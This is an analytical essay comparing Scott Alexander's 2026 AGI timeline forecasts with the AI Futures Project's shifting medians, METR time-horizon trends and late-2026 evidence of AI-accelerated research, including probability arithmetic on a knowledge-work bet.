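His main evidence that these problems were going away came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. Time horizons had been growing exponentially, and Alexander thought they would cross the human level near the early end of his range. He had the impression that qualities like situational awareness were improving about as fast.

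The trend alone therefore points to a date well before 2034. His median is that late because he thought the trend might break. Progress could be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less training data. AI might need to learn continuously on the job, and letting it write notes to itself might be a poor substitute. He also expected a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which would slow AI progress more if algorithmic progress had depended on computing power more than he thought.

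Alexander put the last 25% of his probability after 2045, mostly in case he was "fundamentally wrong about everything". He wanted to allow for the possibility that smart people who expect AI to develop slowly were right. *AI as Normal Technology* is one example of this view. He called the research group Epoch the smartest people he knew of with late timelines, and said he needed to study their views more.

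AI could bring the whole timeline forward by speeding up its own research. Alexander called this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He wrote that nobody knows what happens when a company has far more research talent than computing power, so the process could fizzle out or "go vertical".

With this much uncertainty, he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, preferring Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He agreed with Lifland more in conversation, and he couldn't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument about computing power. He also admitted to "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning he was wary of straying too far from what most people expect.

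Alexander wasn't the only one who didn't completely follow Kokotajlo. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog about his differences with Kokotajlo, Lifland wrote that he didn't feel he fully understood one of Kokotajlo's arguments either, about how AI could start improving faster than the difficulty of its tasks grew. He guessed that their biggest difference outside their models was "vibes". Recent progress in coding felt to Kokotajlo as if it led to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while to Lifland it felt slower, so Alexander was partly choosing between two experts' intuitions.

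### The bet on knowledge jobs

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered Alexander a bet. The commenter reasoned that if there was a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, there must be a 25% chance that employment in knowledge work would collapse by then, so Alexander should be willing to risk $1,000 to win $3,000.

Even if the commenter was right about employment, Alexander would only break even on average at those odds, since a 25% chance of winning $3,000 balances a 75% chance of losing $1,000. But other readers pointed out that he had separated what AI can do from what employers use it for. He gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that AI does half of knowledge work jobs within three years of AGI. Together, these imply about a 6% chance of both, with the jobs going by 2030 at the latest. Taking the bet at that probability would lose him $750 on average, and his chance of winning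 would be lower still because the commenter's deadline for the collapse was three years earlier.

(The 6% assumes the two are independent. It also leaves out AGI arriving in 2028 or 2029 and spreading very quickly, so the chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 should be a little higher.)

In the discussion, a technical lead at a software company wrote that the job had become almost unrecognisable in 18 months. A knowledge worker at a state agency replied that nothing had changed there, and that the agency's technology might even go backwards because the IT department couldn't keep its software updated.

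Alexander based his ten-year median for the diffusion gap on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where it was invaluable. He halved that figure because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than PC companies' revenue did at the same stage. AGI could also do much of the work of installing itself and training staff. He thought regulation was the strongest reason to expect a longer gap, but noted that it had delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

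In a reply that appears to be his, Alexander said he wasn't sure employment would collapse even if AI could do the work. AI was already writing more than 90% of code, and the market for programmers had barely changed. This is a fair answer to the bet, but it makes his AGI forecast harder to check, because someone would have to test directly whether AI can do 90% of these jobs, and he didn't say how.

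### The team's dates move later, then earlier

The forecasts Alexander deferred to had already changed direction once. The table gives medians, except in the last row. The coding milestone is the superhuman coder for the April 2025 forecast and the Automated Coder for later ones, and AGI means TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, coding | Lifland, coding | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
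| April 2025 | none given | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | about late 2027 | little changed | November 2028 | little changed |
| November 2026 | none given | none given | 35–65% before 2028 (team) | 35–65% before 2028 (team) |

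The AI Futures Project made its first big revision with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new simulation that put the automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The team attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. Under Lifland's estimates, about two of the five years came from assuming that early AI systems would speed up research less, partly because the old timelines model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns. Another year came from including the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model had left out. The remaining two came from changed estimates, including slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.

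This supports Alexander's doubts about computing power. The team had decided that its model gave too little weight to this bottleneck by the time he wrote that he couldn't follow the argument for ignoring it.

Kokotajlo went along with the new model somewhat reluctantly. He wrote that he still intuitively expected events to follow *AI 2027*, but a year or two slower, and that this intuition was probably wrong.

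By April the team was moving its dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The team estimated that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario. These were the current forecasts when Alexander wrote his post.

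In August, the AI Futures Project raised that estimate to 70–90% and added a new way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the speed-up would have to reach 20 times. If the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

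In the full model, the doublings get shorter as AI automates more of the work. The model gave October 2027 by this method, according to a reader who quoted the forecast website in the comments on the AI Futures Project's update. The reader also gave Kokotajlo's median for AGI as November 2028 and his estimated probability of AGI by the end of 2027 as 23%, down from 25%.

### Comparing like with like

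In Alexander's typical story, AGI arrives in 2031, four years later than in the scenario. His median is seven years later than the scenario's date, but that date is a mode, and comparing the two repeats the mistake newspapers made with Kokotajlo's forecasts.

The medians his co-authors held at the time are a better comparison for Alexander's. His median of 2034 was about five years later than Kokotajlo's and within about a year of Lifland's, as one would expect from someone who sided with Lifland. But Alexander was forecasting AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, which should arrive before the milestone his co-authors used, AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. He was therefore a little more cautious than the dates suggest.

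He and Kokotajlo were much closer on 2027. Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by then, and Kokotajlo's figure before August was also 25%, for a harder milestone. They disagreed mainly about how long AGI would take if it didn't arrive almost immediately. Kokotajlo thought it would probably come within another year or two, while Alexander thought it could easily take another decade.

The difference between Alexander's estimates and the scenario grows after AGI. In the scenario, superintelligence follows AGI within months, in December 2027. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will surpass the top geniuses four years after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2031, that would happen in 2035, eight years later than in the scenario. In his typical story, the more powerful kind of superintelligence, which could do a century of work in a year, arrives in the late 2030s, at least ten years after the scenario's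 date.

His figures also give a rough chance of events going as fast as in the scenario. He put 25% on AGI by 2027 and 25% on a gap of less than a year between AGI and superhuman AI. The chance of both is about 6% if the two are independent, and it can't be more than 25%. It is probably somewhere between, because AI that speeds up its own research would make both more likely. For example, if AGI by 2027 raised the chance of a short gap to 50%, the chance of both would be 12.5%. These estimates are all slightly high, because a gap of almost a year could delay superhuman AI until late 2028.

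This range includes the 20% he gave in April 2025, but his view may still have changed. If the 20% covered the whole schedule, he had probably become more doubtful, because the June figures would give 20% only if he thought a short gap was 80% likely if AGI came by 2027 and about 7% likely otherwise. If the 20% covered only AGI by the end of 2027, he had become slightly more confident, since his June estimate for that was 25%.

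In the second case, the change is bigger than it looks, because fourteen months had passed without AGI. Alexander gave 25% in June 2026. Someone who gave a 20% chance in April 2025 and then learned only that AGI had not yet arrived would have lowered it to about 12% if the monthly chance was constant, or about 17% if it rose steadily from zero.

### Had he changed his mind?

Alexander answered no in a footnote to *My AI Opinions*. He wrote that he had said at the time that his timelines were "a bit longer" than the team's median member's. He still considered the scenario plausible and "slightly faster than my median".

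He was right about the direction. Nobody who had listened to him in April 2025 should have been surprised that his median wasn't 2027.

The footnote is less convincing about the size of the gap. One of the statements he quoted put his median "later in the 2020s or early 2030s", and 2034 is outside that range. If his median in April 2025 was 2033, it had moved by a year, which is trivial for a forecast like this, but if it was 2029, it had moved by five. Seven years is also more than "slightly" suggests, and neither of the two statements compares him with the team's median member.

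The definitions could explain some of the difference. In the launch post, Alexander gave the range just after discussing Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, and he didn't say what AI would have to do to qualify. So his views may have hardly changed, and he may only have defined his terms. But if the 20% was for AGI by 2027, his forecast had widened, with more probability on the next eighteen months and a later median. "No" is a fair answer to anyone who thought he had abandoned a 2027 forecast, since he never had one, but it is too strong as a description of his numbers.

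### What happened in November

METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

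All of them now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. As late as 30 September, Kokotajlo (2026) had guessed in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that there was about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

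Alexander had argued for an early date by extending a trend, and Lifland and colleagues now did the same with newer data. They calculated that if AI kept improving at its recent pace, without speeding up further, AI able to replace human researchers would probably arrive by the end of 2027. They got mid-2028 when they instead extended the growth in how much people said AI sped up their own work, though people may overestimate that speedup.

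This is good evidence for the early part of Alexander's range, but weaker evidence about the 90% of knowledge work jobs in his definition, most of which have little to do with AI research. Tadepalli (2026) made a similar objection to the team's update in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argued that METR's findings about Anthropic concern the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines usually expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI has to learn other fields where data is harder to collect. He also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to the speed-up, along with AI's own work.

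Still, sceptics were now giving probabilities that would have sounded bold in April 2025. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Alexander's June estimates for a similar event by the same date range from 6% to 25%, so Erdil, the sceptic in this discussion, was near the top of Alexander's range.

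The June estimates appear to be Alexander's latest for AGI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), dated 19 November, discusses a different kind of forecast, which AI systems now make at least as well as the best humans. If he still defers to the team on timelines, his June numbers are out of date. Any AI that meets the TED-AI definition could also do 90% of knowledge work jobs, so even the bottom of the team's range implies at least a 35% chance of AGI, as he defines it, by the end of 2027.
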